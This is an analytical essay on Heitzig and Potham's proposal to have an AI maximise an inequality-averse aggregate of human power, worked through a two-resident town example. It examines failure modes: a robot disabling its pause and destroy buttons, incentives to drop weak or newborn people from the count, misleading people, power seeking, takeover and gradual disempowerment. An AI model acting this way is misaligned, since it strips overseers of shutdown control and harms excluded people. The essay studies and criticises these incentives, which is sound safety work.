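Heitzig and Potham list several weaknesses in their own work. One is that they haven't studied how far one person can influence another's power, which they say requires both game theory and experiments. This matters for Ada because much of the case for weakening her depends on whether her decisions affect Ben.

They also worry about "wishful thinking", in which the AI ends up with a convenient but inaccurate world model. This could happen in the choice of possible goals. If the model distinguished 256 ways for Ben to arrange his shop window, he would gain 8 bits and match Ada, although nothing in the town had changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a possible goal, so that no one has to choose the list separately. But they name another possible source of error in how finely the model divides the world into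 states, which someone still has to decide.

Both papers call for thorough red-teaming by outsiders, who would deliberately look for ways to make the approach fail. Published criticism of the aggregate is hard to find, and the closest independent experiments, by Yang and colleagues, did not use an inequality-averse score. In a small direct test, a robot could give the weaker of two simulated people a key in two ways, one of which also locked most of the stronger person's doors.

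## Floors under each person's power

Heitzig and Potham's formula doesn't guarantee Ben any particular amount of power, because gains for enough other people can make up for what he loses. A floor would require the objective to secure a minimum amount of power for each person, much like the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

### Having enough

The best-known philosophical case for floors is Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), which argues that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same but that each should have enough". Frankfurt was writing about money, and he thought people have enough when it is reasonable for them to be content with no more. This standard doesn't depend on what others have, but it may vary with a person's aims and circumstances, as *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?*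 (2016) explains. Temkin objects that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, since egalitarians agree that unequal incomes aren't bad in themselves.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, applies the idea to how well people's lives go. He imagines a choice between giving fine wine to 10 rich people, raising them from level 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, raising them from 90 to 92. He would give it to the super-rich, because he thinks that once people's lives are good enough, being worse off than somebody else gives them no special claim. People below that level get absolute priority, and the worse off they are, the more it matters to help them.

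This view deals well with a case that Heitzig and Potham's formula handles badly, where Ada has 18 bits of power and Ben has 10. If 10 bits are enough, neither has a special claim, so there is no reason to take seven bits from Ada to give Ben one.

Temkin suspects that people agree with Crisp about the wine because they picture film stars who all have more money than they could ever need, and so forget that one group is supposed to be worse off. A gap in power is harder to ignore. Suppose everyone has plenty of control over their own life, but one person also controls the army. Everyone has enough, so on Frankfurt's view there is nothing to object to.

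Paula Casal accepts that it matters whether people have enough, but rejects the claim that nothing else about the distribution matters once they do. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007) summarises her view as saying that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. That seems right for power too, so a designer should use a floor under each person's power alongside an aggregate measure, not in place of one.

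Heitzig and Potham defend their aggregate by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. A floor fits that idea better than the aggregate does, because a floor holds no matter how many other people would gain from breaking it.

### A fixed minimum

Suppose the town's AI must leave everybody with at least 2 bits. That rules out change C, which leaves Ada and Ben with 1 bit each, but allows changes A, B and D. An AI that minimizes only the gap can still cut Ada down to Ben's level, but the floor stops it from going lower. If the AI instead maximizes mean − λ × variance with λ = 0.2, the floor makes no difference, because the AI stops cutting Ada's power at 7 bits.

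Raising the floor to 3 bits doesn't solve this. Ben now starts below the floor, so doing nothing violates it, while change B satisfies it. If the AI also aims to close the gap, it has two reasons to choose B. With a monotone aggregate, it would prefer to give Ben the road and let Ada keep her other nine decisions. The floor therefore limits how far an AI can level down, but only the choice of aggregate can remove the reward for levelling down.

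Adding a floor to Heitzig and Potham's aggregate also makes ξ easier to choose. A floor of 1 bit protects everyone's last decision whatever ξ is, so the designer can leave ξ low. The floor still doesn't help Ada in change B, where nobody's power falls close to 1 bit.

### When the floor comes first

Some people can't reach the floor. Suppose a third resident, Cleo, is seriously ill and has 1 bit of power, and no treatment could bring her up to 2. If the floor is a strict constraint, every action violates it, and the AI has no basis for choosing among the actions.

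Most philosophers who defend sufficiency avoid this problem by asking for enough "or as close to enough as is possible" (Knight 2021, *Enough is too much*). This also avoids a problem with counting how many people have enough. If the floor were 2 bits, an AI that maximized that count would raise one person from 1.9 bits to 2 rather than another from 0 to 1.9.

But the same philosophers usually give this goal absolute priority, so even Cleo's smallest gain outweighs any loss above the floor. If cancelling eight of Ada's decisions freed enough money to raise Cleo from 1 bit to 1.01, the AI would have to cancel them, and it would have to do the same to a thousand other residents with 10 bits each. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1, Cleo would have to rise to about 1.99 bits to make up for Ada's loss alone.

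Knight calls this the excessiveness objection. If 100 units are enough, a defender of absolute priority must prefer two people at 100 each to one at 200 and one at 99. They must also let billions of people fall from 200 to 100 so that one person below the threshold can gain a single unit. Crisp tries to avoid such results by exempting trivial benefits from this priority. Knight replies that this only moves the problem, because a tiny increase in a benefit could then turn it from one that counts for almost nothing into one that outweighs everything above the threshold.

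The same problem could arise with Ben. He has exactly 2 bits only if his decisions always work. If each of his four options works 99 times out of 100, he has 1.97 bits, and the AI would have to treat that 0.03-bit shortfall as more urgent than any loss Ada might suffer above the floor.

Risk is another problem for floors. Knight imagines an airport that can either safely overhaul a shabby terminal or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. He thinks building it would be justified. An AI that had to avoid every risk of pushing someone below the floor couldn't build the new terminal or almost anything else.

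Defenders of absolute priority worry about the opposite mistake. They argue that if small benefits can add up without limit, enough minor pleasures will outweigh one person's agony. In an often-discussed case, someone is suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing them would interrupt the World Cup final for a huge audience. Knight agrees intuitively that we should stop the shocks, but thinks the example is misleading because the victim is an identified person and the viewers are an anonymous mass. That reply is less convincing for an AI that runs a town, since it may know exactly who will lose.

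Knight's alternative is to give the floor extra weight without making it absolute. For example, each bit below the floor could count eleven times as much as a bit above it. Cleo would then have to gain at least 0.73 bits to justify Ada's loss of eight. But Ben's fall from 2 bits to 1 would be acceptable if twelve people above the floor gained one bit each, so he would lose the guarantee that an absolute floor gives him. The designer also has to choose both the floor and the weight, which Knight admits is a heavier burden than prioritarians face.

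A compromise would be to make a very low floor strict, such as a person's last bit of power, and put extra weight on power between that floor and a higher one. The AI still couldn't meet the strict floor for someone in a permanent coma, so it would need a separate rule for people it can't help.

Giving the floor absolute priority also rules out reducing someone's power below it for good reasons. Knight's example involves people who deserve less because of what they have done. With power, a more practical reason is the danger someone poses. A violent prisoner may have fewer options than the floor requires, and an AI that put the floor before everything else might have to release them.

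### Nobody below their present power

The designer could instead forbid the AI to leave anyone with less power than they have now. Ada loses at least seven bits in each of the four changes, so this rule blocks them all. The AI could still give Ben new decisions, as long as none of them came from Ada.

A floor set at each person's starting level of power protects whoever is strong when someone switches the AI on. Even if Ada always refused to let Ben's van through, the AI couldn't take away her veto. A dictator would be safe too, because elections, courts and term limits all work by taking power from somebody. Anyone who knew the rule was coming would also have a reason to seize power first.

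The effect of a floor depends on which day's power is used as the baseline. If the AI updates each person's baseline every night, it can make emergency powers permanent. Suppose Ada takes charge of every road during a flood. By the next morning, control of those roads is part of her baseline, and the AI may not help the town take them back. If the designer instead fixes the baseline on one day, the AI will still be protecting the people who held the most power that day decades later, and people born since then will have no baseline.

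Capping the protection would help. The AI could protect each person's starting power, but only up to 5 bits. Ada could then not fall below 5 bits or Ben below 2, so changes A, B and C would still be ruled out, but a dictator with 30 bits could lose 25. Nobody starts below their own floor, so the AI can meet every floor at the start, though an accident could later make that impossible. The rule doesn't require the AI to raise Ben's power, so any gain for him would have to come from the aggregate. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1, Ada could still lose 5 bits in exchange for a gain to Ben of 0.19.

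### A floor for aggregate power

Heitzig and Potham suggest a limit for an AI whose main job is to assist a particular person. The AI may do what that person wants only if it expects that human power as a whole will not decrease in the long run. With the minus signs removed, equation 34 in their 2026 appendix allows an action when

expected value of 2^(−L(next state)) ≤ 2^(−ηP(now)) / (1 − γ)

Today's penalty is 2^(−ηP(now)), which is high when people have little power. The discount factor γ is 0.99 if each day's delay reduces a penalty's weight by 1%. If today's penalty continued forever, the discounted total would be 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) times today's penalty, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. The right-hand side is therefore the total penalty if aggregate power stays as it is. When ρ is 1, the left-hand side is the total that the AI expects, on average, if it takes the action.

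With ξ, η and ρ all at 1, the town's penalty today is 0.251, so the limit is 25.1.

| Permanent change | Penalty per day | Discounted total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 25.1 | Just |
| Change A | 0.5 | 50 | No |
| Change B or D | 0.25 | 25.0 | Yes |
| Change C | 1 | 100 | No |

Change B passes because Ben's gain offsets Ada's loss. Ben could also lose power. If he has two neighbours with 1 bit each, the AI may take one of his two decisions as long as each neighbour gains a bit. The limit applies to the aggregate, so it does not set a floor under any one person's power.

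Doing nothing meets the floors only if the AI expects no one's power to decline by itself. If it foresees a decline that it can't prevent, no action meets them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that similar constraints on long-term power may be impossible to meet.

The limit also moves, because the AI calculates it from the current state. Suppose a storm wrecks Ben's van, leaving him with 1 bit. Today's penalty doubles to 0.501 and the limit rises to 50.1, so the AI may leave him there. It could also replace the van and cut Ada to 2 bits, for a total of 50.0. That would leave the town in the same state as change A, which the AI was not allowed to make the day before. The same thing happens if a thief or a coup causes the loss.

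Losses that the AI causes on purpose can also loosen the limit. Suppose it imposes change C for ten days while it rebuilds the road, after which Ben will have a third decision. This plan is within the limit on the first day because the AI expects to finish the road. On the second day, the town is already in change C and the limit is 100, so leaving everything on the timetable permanently would also be within the limit. If the person the AI works for has lost interest in the road by then, the AI has no reason under the limit to finish it.

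Heitzig and Potham also mention requiring that long-term power never fall below its starting level. That would close this loophole, but the AI might be unable to meet the requirement after the storm. A designer could have the AI remember the starting level and work back towards that level whenever it can.

To protect individuals over time, a designer could borrow another idea from the same appendix, where Heitzig and Potham calculate each person's power across the rest of their life before combining people. A floor on this lifetime figure would let Ben's power dip during roadworks, but would not let the AI offset his permanent loss with somebody else's gain. Heitzig and Potham prefer to combine people first, mainly for practical reasons, such as being able to compare humanity's power with that of AI systems and to train an AI on the result more easily.

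### How many bits are enough

A floor in bits means little until someone has decided how finely the AI's model describes the world. If the model records whether the bakery opens and whether the van goes out, Ben has four options, or 2 bits. If it also records whether the van goes to the school or the hospital, he has six options, or 2.58 bits. If it records only whether the town gets bread, he has 1 bit. His life is the same in all three models, but with a floor of 2 bits he is at the floor in the first, above it in the second and below it in the third.

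Trivial choices, like how Ben arranges his shop window, can add up to many bits. A prisoner with ten books can put them on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders. If each order counts as a separate goal in the model, the prisoner has almost 22 bits, more than twice as many as Ada.

If every possible state of the world counts as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, even someone with no choices can have power by their measure. Suppose nothing a person does can change the course of their days. Each future day is then a goal they are certain to attain. With a discount of 1% per day, the squared chances add up to about 50 over a long life, or 5.7 bits. If the model divides time into hours, the same person has 10.2 bits. Under a floor of 5 bits, this person would count as safe in both cases.

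If a more detailed model gives everyone the same number of extra bits of power, Heitzig and Potham's aggregate still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But the extra bits can lift people above a floor without changing their lives.

### Naming the powers instead

A floor could instead list specific things each person must be able to do, such as vote, refuse an order, leave, or switch an AI system off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes this approach with ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and living a life of normal length. She holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a basic level of capability.

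Her list belongs to the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. The approach also inspired Heitzig and Potham, but they avoid lists. They point out that lists are hard to compile and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one. Their measure relies mostly on which actions lead to which states.

A list has advantages, though. The prisoner with ten books fails it because the prisoner can't leave, however many ways there are to arrange the books. A list also deals with a veto that Ada is never expected to use, which Ben's score in bits doesn't reflect. A floor that guarantees Ben can leave without anyone's permission would require the AI to open the road permanently.

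The power to switch a system off may be the best argument for a list, because an AI that is told to increase people's power, measured in bits, can have a reason to take that power away. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits with a robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot controls whether its pause and destroy buttons work. With a discount of 1% per step, the robot disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in eleven steps. Both decisions increase human power as the robot measures it. Anyone who thinks people should be able to switch off an AI even when it is useful to them has to add that as a separate requirement.

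A list wouldn't prevent change A, because Ada could still vote, refuse and leave after losing the valves and funds. The AI would also need a monotone aggregate.

The items on a list are also matters of degree. Ben may be able to leave, but only on foot, or only on some days. Knight says the same of Nussbaum's capabilities, and argues that a separate threshold for each multiplies the excessiveness problem, because a tiny shortfall in any of them could justify huge losses elsewhere. The designer could use Heitzig and Potham's C to set a precise floor, such as requiring that Ben have at least a 95% chance of getting out of town on any day he wants to. Someone would still have to justify the 95%, and Nussbaum would want the community to settle such details according to local beliefs and circumstances.

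Some of the listed powers will conflict. If the AI runs a ventilator at the town's hospital, Ben can't have an unconditional power to switch the AI off while the patient has a guaranteed power to go on living. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might stop working at any step. That would help here, because the AI would have a reason to make sure the ventilator can run without it.

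## Power and people left out of the count

A floor or an aggregate protects only the people a designer counts. In change D, Ada and Ben have 3 bits each and the AI has 20. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate gives this the same score as change B, where the AI still has 4 bits, because it sums only people's power. Long before AI, political philosophers discussed a similar gap in governments that treat all their subjects alike.

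### Equal subjects of one ruler

Dworkin (1990), in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, distinguishes horizontal equality of political power, which is among private citizens, from vertical equality, which is between citizens and officials. Horizontal equality alone is compatible with tyranny: "In totalitarian dictatorships private citizens have equal political power: none." He adds that one-party states usually take care to give every citizen exactly one vote for the party.

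Change D is horizontally equal in the same way. Ada and Ben have equal power, while the AI has 17 bits more than either of them.

Democracies don't come close to vertical equality either. Dworkin asks how the United States could give every voter as much power over national affairs as a junior congressman without abolishing representative government. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality favours representative democracy over oligarchy and hereditary monarchy, but that officials' wide discretion between elections is still a problem on grounds of equality. So a gap in power between the residents and the AI isn't enough to condemn an arrangement. People put up with powerful officials partly because they can vote them out, but nothing in change D lets Ada and Ben vote out the AI.

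Dworkin considers a way around the problem. A person's impact is the difference they make on their own, for instance by voting, while their influence also includes what they achieve by persuading others. A senator who always votes as most constituents wish has far more impact than any voter. But learning that the senator personally favours a tax cut raises the chance of the cut no more than learning that some other constituent favours it, so the senator has no extra influence. An AI that always did what most residents wanted would likewise have no more influence than Ben, even with a million options.

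But he doesn't think equal influence is a good ideal. On questions of right and wrong, we want officials to lead rather than follow. Among citizens, he thinks we can object to a Rockefeller's influence because the wealth behind it is unjust, without objecting to people whose influence comes from study or an admirable life. Whether he would object to Ada's 10 bits would presumably depend on how she came to run the utilities.

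Josse, in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, replies that political equality requires equal impact, and that equal impact is desirable between citizens and officials as well as among citizens. This is a much stricter demand on an AI, because even perfect obedience would not satisfy it.

### An equal say, or none

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) tries to justify democracy by appealing to social equality. He requires, roughly, that if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say. Taken literally, this requirement is also met when nobody in a town has a say, for example if the town tosses a coin to decide whether to open a road or leaves the decision to an outsider.

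In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) describes a lottery that does give people a say. In lottery voting, everybody casts a vote, and one randomly drawn ballot determines the outcome. Everyone has an equal chance of deciding, although the majority may lose.

Heitzig and Potham's formula can tell these procedures apart. Suppose the road is the only thing at stake, and the model treats Ada and Ben as equally likely to want it open or closed. With ξ at 1, the scores are:

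| Who decides about the road | Ada | Ben | Aggregate (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 bit | −1 bit | −1.32 |
| Ada or Ben, by lottery voting | 0.17 bits | 0.17 bits | −0.83 |
| A coin toss | −1 bit | −1 bit | −2 |
| An outsider who always keeps it open | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 |

Under lottery voting, Ben gets his way whenever the town draws his ballot and half the time when it draws Ada's, so his chance is 75%. With a coin toss, his chance is 50% whatever he wants, and the measure goes below zero because the outcome depends entirely on luck.

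The formula scores an equal say higher than no say, which counts in its favour. But it also gives a higher score when the outsider decides than when Ada does, because Ben can at least rely on a road that is always open. If the outsider is the AI, the score rises when a decision passes from a person to the AI.

In *Replies*, a response to critics, Kolodny describes two remedies for inferiority that stems from how a society is set up. One is to give people equal influence over the set-up, and the other is to change it so that it gives nobody greater power, authority or undeserved regard. Neither is certain to lead to democracy. Arneson (2019) argues in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* that standards of this kind can require nondemocratic arrangements, discussing both Kolodny and the republican philosopher Philip Pettit.

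### Power by permission

Republicans, in Pettit's sense, trace their idea of freedom to ancient Rome and hold that a slave whose kind master allows everything is still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person's choice by having the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never does. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker speak. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty, because speaking out depends on the employer's permission.

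He asks only for enough protection that people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes secure this without the law. The republican demand therefore allows unequal bits, as long as something stops the stronger party from using its power at will.

Kolodny's preferred objection is to subordination, which on Pettit's account of his view can hold only between individual, natural persons. If so, Ben isn't subordinate to the AI, however much power it has. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right. Pettit's definition of domination fits this case more directly because it refers to any agent, but applying it would require showing that an AI is an agent in the relevant sense.

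Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks Pettit's argument applies even to a superintelligent AI that wishes people well. Such an AI could interfere in people's choices without considering their interests, so people would be like the pets of kind owners. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad. Sparrow and Luck can agree on every prediction and still disagree about this, because Sparrow objects to what the AI could do, even if it never does it.

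Heitzig and Potham's measure can't capture that complaint, for the same reason that it gave no weight to a veto Ada was never expected to use. It can even favour misrepresenting a person's options, which Pettit counts as interference. Heitzig and Potham warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would lead everyone into a bad outcome.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination from two other ways AI could disempower people. People are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they lack food, shelter or friends. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

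A measure of individual power detects incapacitation fairly well, but it can miss disenfranchisement. If Ada and Ben each had 30 bits' worth of choices about their homes and businesses while the AI settled everything about the town, they would still have excellent scores. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that the aggregate could also include the power of groups, based on what their members can attain together. That would help only if the model included enough goals about the town as a whole, since otherwise private choices would still dominate the aggregate.

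### Help that counts as the person's own

Heitzig and Potham's AI takes its own behaviour as given when it calculates Ben's chance of attaining a goal. If it will always open the bakery when Ben asks, his chance of getting the bakery open is 1, whether or not he has a key.

Suppose the AI takes over every valve, fund, road and oven in town, but does whatever Ada and Ben ask with the things they used to control. Ada still has 10 bits and Ben 2, and with ξ at 1 the aggregate stays at 1.994. If the AI then offers Ben three more yes-or-no choices, such as whether it repairs his roof, he has 5 bits and the aggregate rises to 4.96, even though neither of them can now do anything without asking the AI.

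The measure has to count help in some way, because Ben's power has always depended on other people, including whoever mills his flour, and an AI that got no credit for helping would have no reason to help. But the measure gives a power that depends on the AI's reliable cooperation the same weight as one Ben could exercise by himself.

This can make dependence look attractive. Suppose Ben could have either 8 bits with the AI's help and 4 if it stopped working, or 9 bits with its help and none without it. An AI that assumes it will always work prefers the second arrangement. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down, and in this example even a small chance of failure is enough to change its choice. With a discount of 1% per day and the other settings at 1, the AI prefers the first arrangement if it expects a daily chance of permanent failure above about 1 in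 48,000, or once in 130 years. They recommend a much higher failure rate, above the AI's discount rate.

They also suggest having the AI allow for the chance that it becomes corrupted and starts to work against human power. That comes closer to the republican worry, because a corrupted AI could withdraw everything it had granted. But the protection depends on how likely the designer assumes corruption to be, and Pettit would object to the AI's position even if that chance were zero.

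Binding commitments look like a better answer to Pettit. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI will often have reason to make them, because people plan better when they know what it will do. If the AI can't go back on a promise to open the road, Ben no longer needs its permission. The result assumes one perfectly rational person and an AI that always takes the best action by its own score. The AI also commits itself only to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy includes disabling its own off switch, the commitment makes matters worse.

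### The pause and destroy buttons

Proposition 10 is the general result behind Heitzig and Potham's example of a robot that controls its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button gives the person an additional yes-or-no decision, worth 1 bit, so the robot has a reason to enable it. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if the robot is destroyed.

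The robot assumes a fixed chance at each step that the person will pause it, and another that they will destroy it. For most combinations of these chances and the value of its help, it disables only the destroy button. It also disables the pause button if the person is too likely to press either button or the help is worth too much.

Their figure for the pause button, less than about one press in eleven steps, belongs to a case where the robot's help raises the person from 90 bits to 100. The proof behind it makes the penalty at each step proportional to 1 divided by the number of bits. Their main formula is steeper, because the penalty doubles with every bit lost. Following the main formula, with ξ, η and ρ at 1 and a discount of 1% per step, gives these limits:

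| What the robot's help is worth | Pause button works if the chance of a pause at each step is below | Destroy button works if the chance of destruction at each step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any chance | 1 in 600 |
| 3 bits | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 bits | 1 in 31 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

The last column assumes that the person never pauses the robot. Heitzig and Potham's general conclusion still holds after the correction, but when its help is worth 10 bits, the robot tolerates pauses only about a hundredth as often as their figure suggests.

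The more useful the robot becomes, the harder it is to switch off. This might be sensible for an ordinary appliance, and if the town's AI keeps the water clean, residents would not want a careless press to shut it down for good. But the calculation leaves out the reason for pressing. It counts only the valuable help a person would lose, so it treats someone who destroys the robot because it has begun to do harm the same as someone who leans on the button by accident.

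Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases aggregate human power. But the robot estimates that increase with its own model. People have most reason to press the button when the model is wrong about how much the robot is helping, and if the model overestimates this, the robot also has more reason to disable the button.

### Power the AI gains along the way

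In the button example, the robot protects power it already has. It may also gain more power as a side effect of helping, for instance through research that people can't fully use. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking".

Suppose Ben starts with 2 bits and the AI with 4, and each year's research gives Ben one more bit and the AI three more. After ten years, Ben has 12 bits, or 4,096 options, and the AI has 34 bits, or about 17 billion. A score that counts only people rises every year but does not reflect the 22-bit gap between Ben and the AI.

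Some of the AI's gains in power will probably be deliberate. Bales uses "power" for things, such as money or control of computing technology, that help many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Increasing human power is one of those objectives, so an AI that wants to give Ben a better road might first acquire a construction company, for the same reason that an AI with a selfish goal would.

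Heitzig and Potham reasonably call it debatable whether this is a problem, at least if the AI's new options concern things that people neither want to control nor suffer from. If the AI can now catalogue distant stars in a billion ways, taking that ability away would benefit nobody, much like change A. But if the new options include closing roads or setting prices, the AI's final say excludes Ben's. His bits reflect this conflict only to the extent that the AI expects to act against him, so the score doesn't measure how much he would lose if that expectation were wrong.

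### Losing control without a takeover

Bales mostly discusses takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting them is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. He mentions but doesn't pursue another route, in which AI spreads into so many areas that the world becomes too complex for people to understand and steer.

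Jan Kulveit and colleagues analysed one such route in a 2025 position paper and called it gradual disempowerment. States and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems can fill those roles, that need weakens, and people may lose influence even if no AI rebels. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper cites this work as background to its own objective.

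In the town, disempowerment could begin with improvements that everyone welcomes. Ben's equipment works 99 times out of 100, which gives him 1.97 bits. The AI takes over the equipment and runs it without failure, which raises him to 2 bits. It does the same with Ada's valves, then with the funds. No one falls below a floor, and the score rises with every handover. After some years, the utilities no longer depend on Ada's skill. Nobody has to bargain with her any more, and her requests count only because the AI still follows them.

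Institutions can have reasons to serve people they don't need. Voters and owners could keep their legal control over AI systems, and taxes on what AI produces could replace taxes on wages. An AI following Heitzig and Potham's objective also has a reason to prevent the decline if it foresees it, because its long-term score includes future losses. This is an advantage over an objective that covers only the present, but it won't help if the AI's model wrongly predicts that whoever runs the utilities in twenty years will still listen to Ada.

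People might also stop using options that remain open to them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a summary of a preprint, describes a simulation of this. A human-like agent chooses repeatedly among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, although their values drift at random. An AI with a perfect model of the human's values and no aims of its own recommends the best action at the moment and slightly raises its value, with one two-hundredth of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the simulated human comes to choose a single action almost every time.

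The summary calls the simulations relatively trivial, and the narrowing depends on the assumption that each recommendation makes an action more rewarding. The narrowing still illustrates a loss that Heitzig and Potham's measure would miss. All four actions remain available, so the agent still has 2 bits, just as Ben keeps his full score if he follows the AI's advice every day for the rest of his life.

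A commenter on the summary objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values properly would preserve those options. The reply was that human values can shift under an AI's influence, so agency needs separate protection. Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by counting possible goals rather than actual ones, so their AI can't raise its score by persuading Ben to want less.

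### Who is in the sum

Cicero wrote that liberty is not liberty unless it is equal throughout. As Pettit notes, he was writing about Roman citizens, who did not include Rome's slaves. A rule that treats everyone it covers equally can still leave other people out.

In Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, everyone with a finite amount of power adds a fraction to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score. Suppose ξ is 1 and three people have 5, 5 and 1 bits. Their fractions are 1/32, 1/32 and 1/2, which gives a score of 0.83. Leaving out the weakest person raises the score to 4.

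For Ada and Ben the effect is even larger:

| | Who counts | Aggregate (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ada (10 bits), Ben (2 bits) | 1.994 |
| The AI gives Ben eight more bits | Ada (10 bits), Ben (10 bits) | 9 |
| The AI stops counting Ben | Ada (10 bits) | 10 |

Dropping Ben from the sum scores better than making him as powerful as Ada, because under the disempowerment focus axiom, leaving him out has the same effect as treating him as all-powerful.

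He would also lose all protection. The AI could give both of his decisions to Ada for a score of 12, which would not include his loss. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds were in a similar position. The assistant's objective included only the user, and many bystanders lost influence.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by fixing the set of people in advance. They acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings. An AI that ran a town for decades would soon face them, because people are born, move away and die.

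If Ben dies and the model keeps him in the set with 0 bits, the score falls from 1.994 to about zero, so the AI has a strong reason to keep him alive. If the model removes the dead, his death raises the score to 10. Adding a newborn with 1 bit lowers the score to 0.41, which gives the AI a reason to discourage people from having children. If the designer leaves newborns out to avoid this, the AI has no reason to protect them.

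The incentive could lead an AI to exclude people without openly deciding to. The "wishful thinking" that Heitzig and Potham worry about could arise here if training favours world models that lead to high scores. A model that failed to recognise some of the weakest people, perhaps because they rarely appear in its data, would make the world look better than it is.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. If the AI divides the sum of fractions by the number of people before taking the logarithm, the score for the three people above is 2.42, and leaving out the weakest raises it to 5. A plain average of bits has the same fault, since leaving out Ben raises it from 6 to 10.

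A designer could instead give each person a value of 1 minus their fraction and add up the values. As long as the same people count, this ranks outcomes exactly as Heitzig and Potham's aggregate does. But the three people now total 2.44, and dropping the weakest lowers that to 1.94. Anyone with more than 0 bits adds to the total, so the AI no longer gains by leaving them out, but it does gain by adding people, even very weak ones. It would also gain if its model counted an AI system as a person, because a system with 20 bits would add almost a full point.

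## Ways of counting the power that AI systems hold

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to manage the balance of power between people and AI systems, but their score has no term for what the AI can do. The table compares their score with five ways a designer could include the AI's power, in three situations: the town at the start, the town after change D, and a much poorer town in which Ada, Ben and the AI have 1 bit each. ξ is 1 throughout.

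| How the score treats the AI | Start: Ada 10 bits, Ben 2, AI 4 | Change D: 3, 3 and 20 bits | 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.994 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds it as one more person | 1.67 | 2.00 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts its bits | −2.01 | −18 | −1 |
| Uses people's share of all power | 19.9% | 0.0004% | 33.3% |
| Caps it at 4 bits | 1.994 | not allowed | 0 |
| Assumes it turns hostile | 0.96 | 0 | 0 or less |

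Most designers would want the start to come first, and it does so only in the last two rows.

### The AI as one more resident

The simplest method is to count the AI as a third resident. The starting sum of fractions is then 1/1,024 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.313, which gives a score of 1.67. But the score rises whenever anyone in the sum gains power, so the AI can raise it by strengthening itself. If the AI went from 4 bits to 20 and nothing changed for Ada and Ben, the score would rise to 1.99. Nearly all of change D's improvement comes from the AI's new decisions.

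Inequality aversion makes this worse if the AI is weak. Suppose the AI starts with only 1 bit. It is then the weakest resident, and the score rises if Ben loses one of his two decisions and the AI gains two. A rule meant to protect people with little power would then protect the AI at Ben's expense.

### Subtracting the AI's bits

The designer could instead use

score = P − λ × the AI's bits

where λ sets how much the AI's power counts against it. Change D beats the start by only 0.006 points on P and gives the AI 16 more bits, so any λ above about 0.00035 puts D below the start. A more generous version of D would be harder to rule out. If Ada and Ben came out with 5 bits each and the AI with 20, λ would have to exceed 0.125.

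Equal disempowerment returns when λ is large. At λ = 1, the town where everyone has 1 bit scores −1, compared with −2.01 at the start. The AI could score higher, at 0.99, by giving up three of its own bits and leaving Ada and Ben alone, but it may not have that choice. If it can give up its pumps only by shutting them down, it will do so even if much of the town stops working without water. This can happen once λ is above about two thirds.

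A smaller λ can still block useful help. In the earlier research example, each year's work gave Ben one more bit and the AI three. An extra bit for Ben raises P by almost a full point at first, so a λ above one third rules out even the first year. With λ at 0.3, the research stops after five years, when Ben has 7 bits, though he might well want a sixth year. By then he is closer to Ada's level, and another bit would raise P by only 0.85, less than the 0.9 penalty for the AI's three bits.

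### People's share

Using people's share of the total seems to avoid the need for an exchange rate between their power and the AI's. Adding up options doesn't work, because people would hold 98% of them at the start, and giving both of Ben's decisions to Ada would raise that to 99.6%. The designer can keep the aversion to inequality by using 2^P as the people's effective number of options. That is 3.98 at the start, and the AI has 16 options, so the people's share is 19.9%.

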